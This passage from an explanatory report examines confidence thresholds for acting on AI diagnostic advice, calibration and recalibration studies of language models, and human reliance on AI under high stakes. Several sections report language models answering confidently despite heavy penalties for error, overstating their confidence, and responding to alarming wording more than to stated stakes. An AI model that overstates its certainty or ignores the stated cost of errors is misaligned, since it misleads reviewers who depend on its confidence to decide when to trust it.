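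A more useful test for the surgeon is one of the intermediate requirements that Kalai and colleagues describe. It requires forecasts to match outcomes on average over the days when the forecast was above some value. If that value is her own threshold, passing the test means that the recommendations she accepts are worth accepting on average. The hospital should therefore count errors separately for the recommendations she would act on.

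### How many cases a high threshold needs

Confirming that an error rate is very low takes many cases. Suppose a hospital follows up 300 recommendations for which the system stated at least 99% confidence, and finds that all 300 were right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. By the usual statistical convention of accepting a 5% risk of being wrong, the hospital can conclude that the error rate is below about 1%. With no errors in n cases, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so the hospital would need about 3,000 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

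| Threshold | Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 29 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

One error in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need roughly 475 cases with only one error to bring it back below 1%.

All of these cases must be ones in which the system stated very high confidence. If it states 99% or more for one patient in twenty, the hospital must assess 6,000 patients to collect 300 such cases. It must also find out what was wrong with each of those 300 patients. An operation shows whether the bowel was perforated, but if the surgeon does not operate, the patient may recover or go elsewhere without anyone learning whether it was.

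The 5% convention is stricter than the threshold rule, which uses only the average value of p. If the hospital starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, 99 cases without an error are enough to bring its average estimate of p just above 0.99. A hospital that started with a more pessimistic view would need more cases. With 300 cases, the estimate depends mostly on the data and less on the starting assumption.

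This matters most when a check is cheap and quick, because the threshold for acting unchecked is then close to 1. With H = 200 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.995, and the hospital would need about 600 recommendations in a row without an error to meet the 5% convention. Few hospitals will have that evidence for a new system, so the surgeon should usually order a cheap, quick scan, however high the system's stated confidence.

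### When conditions change

A system can be well calibrated in one place and badly calibrated in another. Suppose its developers tuned it at a specialist centre where half the patients had a perforation. An emergency department then uses it on patients with abdominal pain, one in ten of whom has a perforation. A stated 90% means odds of nine to one. At the specialist centre the odds before any tests were one to one, so the test results must have multiplied them by nine. In the emergency department the odds start at one to nine, and multiplying by nine gives one to one, or 50%. With B = 1 and H = 9, operating on such a patient loses 4 on average, even though the stated 90% meets the threshold.

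The hospital can correct this kind of error with arithmetic if it knows how common perforations are among its own patients. The correction assumes that sick people get the same pattern of test results at both places, and that healthy people do too. A different scanner or an older population could make that assumption false.

Language models show how large the change can be. Wang and colleagues asked ten models for answers and stated confidence on several sets of questions. These included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set written by experts in many fields. For five of the models the averages were:

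| Model | Confidence on GPQA | ECE on GPQA | Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam | ECE on Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.886 | 0.506 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.857 | 0.087 | 0.687 | 0.567 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.679 | 0.088 | 0.512 | 0.473 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.907 | 0.144 | 0.858 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.941 | 0.210 | 0.934 | 0.822 |

On the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence was off by about six percentage points. On the harder questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, it was off by about 51, though its average confidence had dropped by less than six points. Qwen's average confidence hardly changed between the two sets. Someone who had measured calibration on the science questions would have had little warning from the stated confidence that the models were mostly wrong on the harder ones. The comparison is harsh because Humanity's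 Last Exam kept questions that leading models of the time had failed. But a reviewer is also likely to want help with unusually hard cases.

Recalibration means adjusting stated confidence to match accuracy on cases with known answers. One method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant before converting them into probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 questions to find the best constant for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was 4.1. On a question with two possible answers, dividing by 4.1 turns a raw 99% into about 75%. After the adjustment, the expected calibration error was 0.046. Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence, but because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, it can't make a system better at separating right answers from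 wrong ones.

Another method, isotonic regression, replaces each raw score with the accuracy observed at about that score, and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested how well this recalibration carries over to a different set of questions. Moon recalibrated 12 versions of small language models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, then had them answer questions from another set, PopQA, whenever the recalibrated confidence was above 0.75. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3, so answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. The models answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than if they had answered none. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the recalibrated confidence tended to be too low. A hospital that uses another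 hospital's recalibration can't tell in advance whether the resulting confidence will be too high or too low.

### Telling the model what an error costs

The surgeon could instead tell the system how bad each error would be and let it abstain when it isn't sure enough. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models discourage abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can never lower the score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ordinary scoring ranks o4-mini higher, but if each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

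Kalai and colleagues first proposed a remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and developed it in the 2026 paper. Each question includes a scoring rule and a threshold t, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). This is the surgeon's rule with B = 1 and H = t/(1 − t), which puts the threshold at t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues' experiments mostly used an equivalent version in which an abstention scores t and a wrong answer scores 0.

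The proposal was tested in February 2026 on four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, abstention rose whenever the stated threshold did. Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt also improved scores. With a penalty of 1 per error, GPT-5's score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The other two models gained less.

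But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were right. A surgeon who asked such a model to answer only when it was more than 90% confident, and then acted on its answers, would have lost on average. The researchers also had each model answer twice and counted an abstention if the two answers disagreed. At a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55.

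Wang and colleagues found that models responded less to stakes in a test called RiskEval, published in January 2026. Their prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only when confidence is above 100/101, or about 99%. The ten models still answered nearly every question, including on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is true. Instructing the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

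Besides the five models in the table above, RiskEval covered Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. Many of these are smaller or cheaper than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, which may explain part of the difference. The prompts also differed. Kalai and colleagues stated the confidence level required, whereas RiskEval gave only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold.

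Moon's November 2026 study suggests that stating the threshold isn't enough for small models. Its main tests used three training stages of four openly available models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B) and stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. But even with that line, the models didn't abstain more when the threshold was higher. Abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when t was raised from 0.5 to 0.9.

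Abstention was already at 93% with t = 0.5, which left it little room to rise, but Moon's other results suggest that this is an incomplete explanation. Without the added line, abstention was much lower and fell by 5.5 points as t rose. In one version, on as many as 40% of questions, the model declined at one threshold and answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. Moon also gave the models an answer together with the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. In eight other open models, including two with 32 billion parameters, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by between −0.6 and 4.8 points.

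Training helped only in part. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tried thresholds it had not seen. The model answered 17% of questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, though it should answer fewer at the stricter threshold. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But a harmless request to keep the reply to a few words made that version answer 93% of questions at 0.75, so a surgeon could not depend on it to abstain.

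### Evidence that confidence does drive abstention

Kumaran and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in March 2026. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and a DeepSeek model on 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They first measured each model's confidence when it could not abstain. They then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option, to see whether the earlier confidence predicted which questions a model would decline.

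When GPT-4o could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence was low. Confidence had about ten times as much influence on whether it abstained as the difficulty of the question or any other factor measured. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

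This correlation might have some other cause, so the researchers also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They averaged its internal activity separately over high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then took the difference. Adding this difference to Gemma's activity on new questions made it more confident, and subtracting it made it less so. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push toward high confidence. This is good evidence that confidence affects abstention. It is also a warning that confidence can rise without any gain in knowledge, since accuracy on the answered questions fell slightly, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

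In the last experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold but did not follow it closely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only 46%. The same wording had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers wrote 20 variations and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. That was reasonable for studying how confidence affects abstention, but a hospital would have to repeat the search for its own model, and a later change to the prompt could undo the result.

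These findings are compatible with those of Moon and of Wang and colleagues. A model's confidence can determine which questions it declines, while the number in the prompt has only a weak effect on how many it declines. The surgeon needs the system to decline the doubtful cases and to use the cutoff that her patient's B and H require.

Wording may explain some of the remaining disagreement. When Kumaran and colleagues first offered the option to abstain, their prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. In Moon's experiments, wording changed abstention much more than the threshold did. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports a small test of more recent models, including GPT-5.4, in which an explicit warning produced more abstention than a factual description of the same risk. A model that responds to alarming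 language could be more cautious about a minor decision described dramatically than about a grave one described flatly.

There is little evidence on newer models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that interpret images, including GPT-5.4, on 6,069 pairs of a picture and an instruction for a robot. When an instruction could refer to more than one object in the picture, the models abstained only 2.6% of the time, and giving them more reasoning made abstention worse. But the study didn't vary the stakes. Newer models have since overtaken the leading ones that Kalai and colleagues tested, and the strongest models of late 2026 may follow a stated threshold much better.

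### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to take the model's confidence, correct it against past results, and have a person or a simple program compare it with the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't make the system act more often, regardless of the prompt. This also relies on the model to report its confidence, which it does better than acting on it, since the models in RiskEval reported some doubt about their answers but didn't act on that doubt.

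Wang and colleagues measured the gain by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, without recalibrating it. To compare results across penalties, they divided each score by one plus the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models improved. GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. But they all still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because their stated confidence was so inflated that many wrong answers passed even a strict threshold. On the GPQA science questions, where calibration was much better, nine of the ten scored above zero with the correct threshold.

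Moon measured confidence by asking each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its own answer was correct, and recalibrated it on questions from the same sets as the test before applying an outside threshold. At t = 0.5, the 12 small models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. At 0.75 they answered 17% and got 82% right, and at 0.9 they answered 4% and got 89% right. The models had failed to respond to the threshold in this way when it was in the prompt. Compared with the "I abstain" instruction, the gain in points was clear at 0.5, uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9.

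The amount of recalibration data mattered too. In a separate test on OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the model scored worse after recalibration with 100 questions than if it had always abstained. With 200 questions it scored slightly better than always abstaining, and with 2,540 a little better still. At a threshold of 0.9, it lost points even with all 2,540. Recalibration therefore worked worst at high thresholds, where correct answers are worth least relative to errors and where a high-stakes reviewer most needs it.

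With an outside threshold, the surgeon's hospital would record the system's stated confidence and the findings from the operation or follow-up, and use that record to correct the figure on her screen. She would then compare the corrected figure with the threshold for her own patient, without any change to the system or its instructions.

The hospital could also cap the corrected figure at the highest confidence its records support. Suppose the records contain 59 recommendations with a stated confidence of 99% or more, and all 59 were right. By the 5% convention, they support a confidence of about 95%. Assuming at first that all error rates are equally likely gives a little over 98%. If the surgeon's threshold for acting unchecked is 99%, neither figure reaches it, and she should order the scan.

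## Whether higher stakes make people judge AI advice more carefully

Psychologists and economists have found good evidence that people adopt a stricter standard when errors have worse consequences, but much less evidence that extra effort improves their judgment. These findings come from people answering questions without AI. A surgeon using AI has to decide how far to believe the figure on her screen, even after the hospital has corrected it. Many people would expect her to do this best when a life depends on it, because she has more reason to look hard at the evidence and demand more of it.

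### Stricter standards and harder thinking

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, studied how people decide whether to answer a question or withhold an answer. In their model, a person estimates the probability that her best answer is right and gives that answer only if the estimate is above some minimum. This minimum is equivalent to the acceptance threshold, and it depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

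In one study, 71 students in Haifa were given the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, they had to answer every question and say how likely each answer was to be right. The second time, they could skip questions. Some students won one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, while others won one and lost ten. The rule H/(H + B) sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.50 when the loss is one shekel and at 10/11, or about 0.91, when it is ten.

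The students moved in the right direction, but not far enough. Their estimated minimum averaged 0.61 with equal payments and 0.84 with the tenfold penalty. After an adjustment for how much each group knew to begin with, students facing the larger penalty were right in 88.7% of the answers they chose to give, compared with 81.4% for the others. The price was fewer right answers overall, 39.1% of all questions instead of 44.6%. (No student had to pay a net loss, so the penalty was milder than it looked, which may be why 0.84 fell short of 0.91.)

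In this experiment H grew tenfold while B stayed the same, so the students were right to become stricter. The result doesn't show what people do when both errors become worse in proportion, which should leave the threshold unchanged.

A strict standard also helps only if people are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. In another experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with misleading ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people believe is Sydney. On the ordinary questions, the students' average confidence was 31% and they got 28% right. On the misleading ones, it was 32% but they got only 12% right, and confidence explained only 3% of the variation in which answers were correct. The students still required almost the same minimum confidence for both kinds, 68% and 63%. Koriat and Goldsmith argued that people have nothing better to go on than how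 sure they feel, because they can't directly check whether an answer is true. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, a higher minimum discards right and wrong answers at the same rate, so accuracy stays the same. Persuasive wrong advice could cause this problem by making a surgeon feel sure of a false diagnosis.

Higher stakes might protect people from mistakes by making them think harder. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* by giving 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people tend to get wrong in predictable ways. For the main comparison, they randomly offered some groups $1.30 for a right answer and others $130, which was more than the median participant earned in a month. The larger reward made students spend 39% longer on each question. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has a tempting wrong answer, it raised the share of right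 answers from 38% to about 48%. They found no clear improvement on the other problems.

One of those problems resembles what a reviewer must do when an AI system raises an alarm. Among women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women who have it and for 9.6% of women who don't. A woman who tests positive has only about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, because so many more women are healthy. People usually give a much higher figure. About 11% of students offered the ordinary reward came within five percentage points of the right answer on problems of this kind stated in percentages. About 8% did so for the large reward, even though they spent nearly 50% longer. The difference could be chance, but the data rule out an improvement of more than about four percentage points.

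Enke and colleagues suggest that high stakes help people resist a hasty first answer, but don't supply a way of solving the problem to someone who lacks one. A surgeon who forgets to consider how rare perforations are might remember if she slows down. If she has never learned to combine that rarity with the system's alarm, more time with the screen probably won't teach her. Experts tend to overrate what incentives can do. The researchers asked 68 experimental economists and Harvard students to predict the results, and on average they expected the move from ordinary to very large rewards to improve performance by about 25%. (In some other tasks, very large rewards have made people perform worse.)

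### When the advice was almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro directly tested how stakes affect people's response to AI advice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, published in July 2026. Across five experiments, 3,132 people recruited online answered six questions about visual details in films, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details the model nearly always got wrong. One question was about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, which is red and white. Participants who asked for advice would see one of three answers at random: blue, bright yellow, or white with dark blue trim.

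In the first two experiments, no money depended on the answers. People without AI said they didn't know or left the answer blank on 36% of questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second. Among people who could consult the model, the figures were 6% and 3%.

The next three experiments added stakes for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 2 explained the payments once, at the start. Study 3 repeated them at every question, in case people forgot. Study 4 also repeated them, but displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

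| Experiment | Stakes | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI access rarely answered "I don't know", whether or not money was at stake. In Study 3, AI access cut such answers from 32% to 2% without stakes and from 41% to 8% with them. The researchers had predicted that stakes would make people decline to answer more often, but that AI advice would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments showed that weakening. In Study 3, stakes raised the rate of declining by nine percentage points without AI and by six points with it, a difference that could easily be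 due to chance. People with AI declined more than four times as often when money was at stake, a much larger relative increase than among people without AI, but from such a low base that they still answered almost every question.

Stakes also made people less likely to ask the AI for advice. When asking was optional, they asked on an average of 4.93 of the six questions with stakes and 5.44 without in Study 2, and on 4.53 with stakes and 5.27 without in Study 3. Stakes raised accuracy among people with AI by five to seven percentage points in all three experiments. Among people without it, accuracy rose only in Study 2. The advice was the same with and without stakes, so the most likely explanation is that people with money at risk ignored it more often.

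Even so, participants with stakes and AI in Study 3 would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time. They got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong, which works out to an average loss of six cents per question. People with the same stakes and no AI lost about half a cent per question.

The confidence ratings in Study 2 help explain why. Without AI or stakes, people rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of questions right, so they had a fair idea of how little they knew. People with AI but no stakes had an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10% right. Stakes raised average confidence from 29.6 to 37.7 among people without AI, but made no clear difference among people with AI, who averaged 73.5 with stakes.

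Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people need less certainty before answering once they have seen a fluent answer. The confidence ratings support another explanation at least as strongly, which is that participants may have used a reasonable threshold but badly overestimated their chance of being right. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the threshold is 0.50, so someone who is about 74% sure should answer. This matters in a hospital because heavier penalties for error can make a surgeon require more confidence before acting, but they won't correct confidence that is already far too high.

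The researchers also argue that following the AI can't have been sensible delegation because its advice was so poor, but participants had little way of knowing it was poor. Several leading models of the time answered most of the same questions correctly, so someone used to them might reasonably have expected good advice about a film. This makes the participants' reliance on the AI easier to excuse, but the result is still a concern for anyone who depends on a reviewer to notice when a normally reliable system has failed.

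The gains in accuracy can't show that higher stakes improved people's judgment, because the experiments included almost no good advice that people could wrongly reject. Accuracy would have risen in the same way if higher stakes had simply made people warier of the AI. With a system that was right 90% of the time, the same wariness would have lowered accuracy.

### When the advice was usually right

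Johnson (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Raising the Stakes*, where the advice was right on 28 of 40 cases (70%). The 52 participants learned to diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants diagnosed all 40 cases alone, then again in a different order with recommendations from an image-recognition system.

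Johnson raised the stakes in two ways at once. In the low-stakes group, participants read that the disease was mild and the treatment low-risk, and they expected a bonus of £1.50 that would shrink if they got less than 75% right. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive and a warning appeared on the screen. These participants expected £4.50, which would shrink if they got less than 90% right. (Everyone actually received £4.50.)

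Participants in the raised-stakes group took longer over their decisions when they had AI support, as Johnson had predicted, but they were no more accurate. Johnson had also predicted that they would over-rely less, but they gave a wrong final answer after wrong advice more often than the low-stakes group did. The median participant in the raised-stakes group kept a correct first answer against wrong advice 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the median rate of switching was 67% in the raised-stakes group and 61% in the low-stakes group. Neither difference was statistically significant. If they are real, they suggest that the raised-stakes group deferred more to the system in general, rather than being worse at telling its good advice from its bad.

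The most surprising result is that participants who took longer over a case resisted wrong advice better only in the low-stakes group. In that group, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time roughly tripled the odds of keeping a correct answer when the system was wrong (an odds ratio of 3.09). In the raised-stakes group, taking longer apparently made almost no difference, because multiplying 3.09 by the change under raised stakes (0.32) gives an odds ratio of 0.99. Johnson describes these participants as increasingly deferring to wrong advice the longer they took, which is a stronger claim than the published estimates support.

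These figures also don't show that deliberation caused anything, because people probably take longest over the cases they find hardest, which are also the cases where they have least reason to trust themselves. Johnson plausibly suggests, though the experiment didn't test it, that people who can't verify their own judgment under pressure may hand the decision to the AI, perhaps partly to share the responsibility.

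The stakes may not have felt different to the two groups. When Johnson asked how important the diagnoses were, the median answer in both groups was 5 out of 5. The longer decision times suggest that the manipulation had some effect, but people may have been responding to the harder bonus target rather than to the imaginary patients.

### Why the two results differ

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Johnson compared groups of 24 and 28 people, and the difference in over-reliance was only just statistically significant. A few unusually deferential participants in one group could have produced it. Marcoccia and colleagues had more than 800 participants in each of their three experiments with stakes, and found the same gain in accuracy in all three.

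The incentives also differed. In the film experiments, participants gained or lost 10 cents on each answer, so a doubtful participant always had something to gain by thinking again. Johnson's bonus depended on accuracy over the whole task. In the raised-stakes group, it began to shrink below 90% and apparently ran out at 75%. At 70%, the score from copying every recommendation, a raised-stakes participant could expect no bonus, while a low-stakes participant would have kept about two-thirds of it. Raised-stakes participants therefore had a strong reason to catch the system's mistakes if they thought they could reach 75%, but otherwise one more correct diagnosis would earn them nothing. Johnson acknowledges that setting the stakes for the whole task is a limitation.

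Differences between the tasks probably mattered too. Both were difficult, but people who have seen a film often know whether they remember a detail such as the uniforms, and can notice when the AI contradicts a clear memory. Johnson's participants had just learned the disease from a tutorial and may have had little sense of which of their diagnoses were sound. A stricter standard can do little when people can't tell which of their answers are right, as Koriat and Goldsmith found with misleading questions. The film participants could also decline to answer, while Johnson's had to choose a diagnosis, so those who lost faith in their own judgment had only the system's to fall back on.

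Finally, the advice was different. If a system is right 70% of the time, a person who is right less often on her own can do better by deferring to it more, even though she will also accept more of its mistakes. Johnson's first six recommendations were all correct, which may have encouraged people to defer more.

Between the two, the film experiments are better evidence about which way people move, because they were much larger and repeated the result. They suggest that small stakes make people somewhat warier of AI advice. But the largest possible gain or loss was 60 cents, and neither researcher varied the stakes of individual decisions while offering a realistic mixture of good and bad advice. An experiment that did both would be a better test of whether stakes improve discrimination. (Haduong and Smith found that higher stakes led people to use AI advice more appropriately, whereas Shaw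 and Nave found that incentives did not eliminate over-reliance.)

### Rejecting the better algorithm

If high stakes make people warier of AI however well it performs, they should also make people turn down good systems. Researchers call reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion". Some apply the term to any dislike of algorithms, but Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, reserve it for people who know that an algorithm performs better and still choose something else.

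One study asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that provides a service, and to choose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide it. Each student saw one of six services. In three of them, mistakes could do serious harm: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. For every service, the instructions gave the algorithm a 70% success rate and the experts 60%. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded. To determine the outcome, they drew a card from a pack of ten, with seven winning cards if they had chosen the algorithm and six if they had chosen the experts, so they could see that the odds were genuine.

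Choosing the experts therefore cost students 40 cents on average, whatever the service. Even so, 49.3% of students chose them for the three grave services, compared with 29.17% for the three trivial ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would think harder about serious decisions and pay more attention to the success rates. They called the result "the tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people turned down the better option more often when doing so could cause more harm.

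However, the six services differ in much more than how serious their consequences are. In 2020, when the students took part, computers already produced weather forecasts routinely, while driverless cars were rare and had a mixed reputation. Students may have relied on these impressions despite the stated success rates. Earlier studies using imagined scenarios had also produced conflicting results on whether more serious consequences increase aversion.

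A later laboratory experiment removed most of this problem. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, gave 150 students a scenario in which a large company needed outside advice on a complex decision. A management consultant succeeded in 60 of 100 cases and a computer program in 70. Only the stated consequences varied. Half the students read that the company's profits would rise or fall minimally. The others read that success would improve profits significantly, while failure would damage them dramatically and threaten the company's survival. Each student earned €1 if the decision succeeded.

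When the consequences were minor, 13 of 75 students (17.33%) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (30.67%) when they were serious. If consequences made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 5.6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The researchers put more emphasis on the 99 business students, among whom the share rose from 11.54% to 36.17%, and suggest that these students were more familiar with such decisions. Subtracting them from the totals shows that the share fell among the other 51 students, from 7 of 23 to 6 of 28. These numbers are too small to show a real reversal, but they suggest that the large difference among business students may be partly due to luck, and that the modest overall difference is the safer figure.

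Together, the two experiments make it fairly likely that serious consequences push some people away from algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reviews possible reasons, including a low tolerance for algorithms' mistakes, a belief that algorithms overlook what is special about an individual, and ethical concerns about automated advice in high-risk decisions. All three would plausibly matter more to someone deciding whether a person or an algorithm should read a brain scan than to someone deciding which should pick a recipe.

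This aversion can coexist with people's readiness to abandon "I don't know" as soon as an AI offers an answer, because the two situations differ. The students in these experiments chose an adviser in advance, knowing the success rates and having a respectable human alternative. The film participants were given a specific, fluent answer to a question they couldn't answer themselves. A surgeon could tell her hospital's managers that she would rather have a second surgeon on duty than a diagnostic system, yet accept the system's advice when no second surgeon is available. In both kinds of experiment, higher stakes made people less willing to use the AI, which helped them avoid bad advice but also led them to miss good advice.

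### When rejecting the algorithm is reasonable

On the figures the students received, graver consequences are a reason to choose the algorithm more often. If success is worth B and failure costs H, the program is worth 0.7B − 0.3H and the consultant 0.6B − 0.4H. The difference is

0.1 × (B + H)

which is always in the program's favour and grows with the stakes. With B = H = 10, choosing the consultant costs 2 on average, and with B = H = 1,000 it costs 200.

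The students didn't face those losses themselves. In the later experiment, choosing the consultant cost them an average of 10 cents, whether or not the company's survival was at risk. Some may have thought that a grave decision should involve a human and been willing to pay 10 cents for that. Calling their choice an error assumes they cared only about the money. The same choice would be serious if they made it for a real company, or for a patient who hadn't agreed to a lower chance of success.

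Outside the laboratory, a reviewer can have better reasons to follow the adviser with the lower success rate. A success rate is an average over many cases, and hers may be unusual. If a diagnostic system is right 70% of the time and a colleague 60%, the colleague may well be the better guide for a patient with the kind of surgical scars that the system tends to misread. Grave cases are often unusual, so this reason will sometimes apply more when the stakes are high. But the reviewer needs to know of some feature that makes the system less reliable for the patient at hand, and the risk that he will die isn't such a feature.

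She may also doubt the 70% figure. If it comes from only 20 cases, of which the system got 14 right, the true rate could be considerably lower, but it could also be higher. Someone who started by treating every success rate as equally likely would now estimate it at 15/22, or about 68%, which is still better than the colleague's 60%. Doubt justifies choosing the colleague only if she has reason to think the figure is too high, for example because the developers tested the system on easier patients.

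Another good reason is that the system's failures may be worse than a person's. Suppose that each failure by the algorithm does k times as much harm as a failure by the expert. If the reviewer has to use one or the other, the algorithm remains the better choice only while

k < 4/3 + B/(3H)

If B = H, the AI's failures would have to be more than about 1.67 times as harmful as the expert's before she should prefer the expert. If H is ten times B, the threshold falls to about 1.37. A system with a better record could therefore still be the worse choice if it occasionally recommends something no surgeon would consider, and this matters more when harm dominates the decision. Worrying about rare, bizarre errors in grave cases isn't necessarily irrational. The students had no such reason to prefer the expert, because in their instructions a failure had the same consequences whoever caused it.

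A human expert can also answer questions. A consultant who has to explain a recommendation may reveal that it depends on a false assumption, and a colleague at the bedside can examine the patient and find something missing from the system's data. Both experiments excluded this by making students choose one adviser or the other, but the surgeon can usually consult both. If a phone call takes two minutes and the delay does the patient little harm, higher stakes make the call worthwhile over a wider range of confidence. She is then right to want another person involved when a life is at risk, as long as she considers the colleague's opinion together with the system's and doesn't simply replace one with the other.

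## What acute stress does to the ability to check

A surgeon who phones a colleague or looks again at an ultrasound to check the system's recommendation can only check as well as she can think at that moment. Acute stress probably impairs thinking, but the average effects in experiments are small, and one ability may even improve. It is unclear whether stress makes people rely on advice more or less.

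According to *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, stress begins when a person judges that a situation exceeds her resources and endangers her wellbeing. *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* describes two pathways through which the body then reacts. The faster one releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, and the slower one releases cortisol, a hormone that frees stored energy.

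Heart rate and sweating increase within seconds and settle within minutes once the threat has passed, while cortisol begins to rise within minutes and stays high for 40 to 60 minutes (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025, *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*). Cortisol peaks 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins (Cingl, 2018, *Social learning under acute stress*). If the surgeon has only five minutes to decide, her heart may be racing because of this patient while most of the extra cortisol in her blood is a response to the previous one.

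### Memory, flexibility and attention

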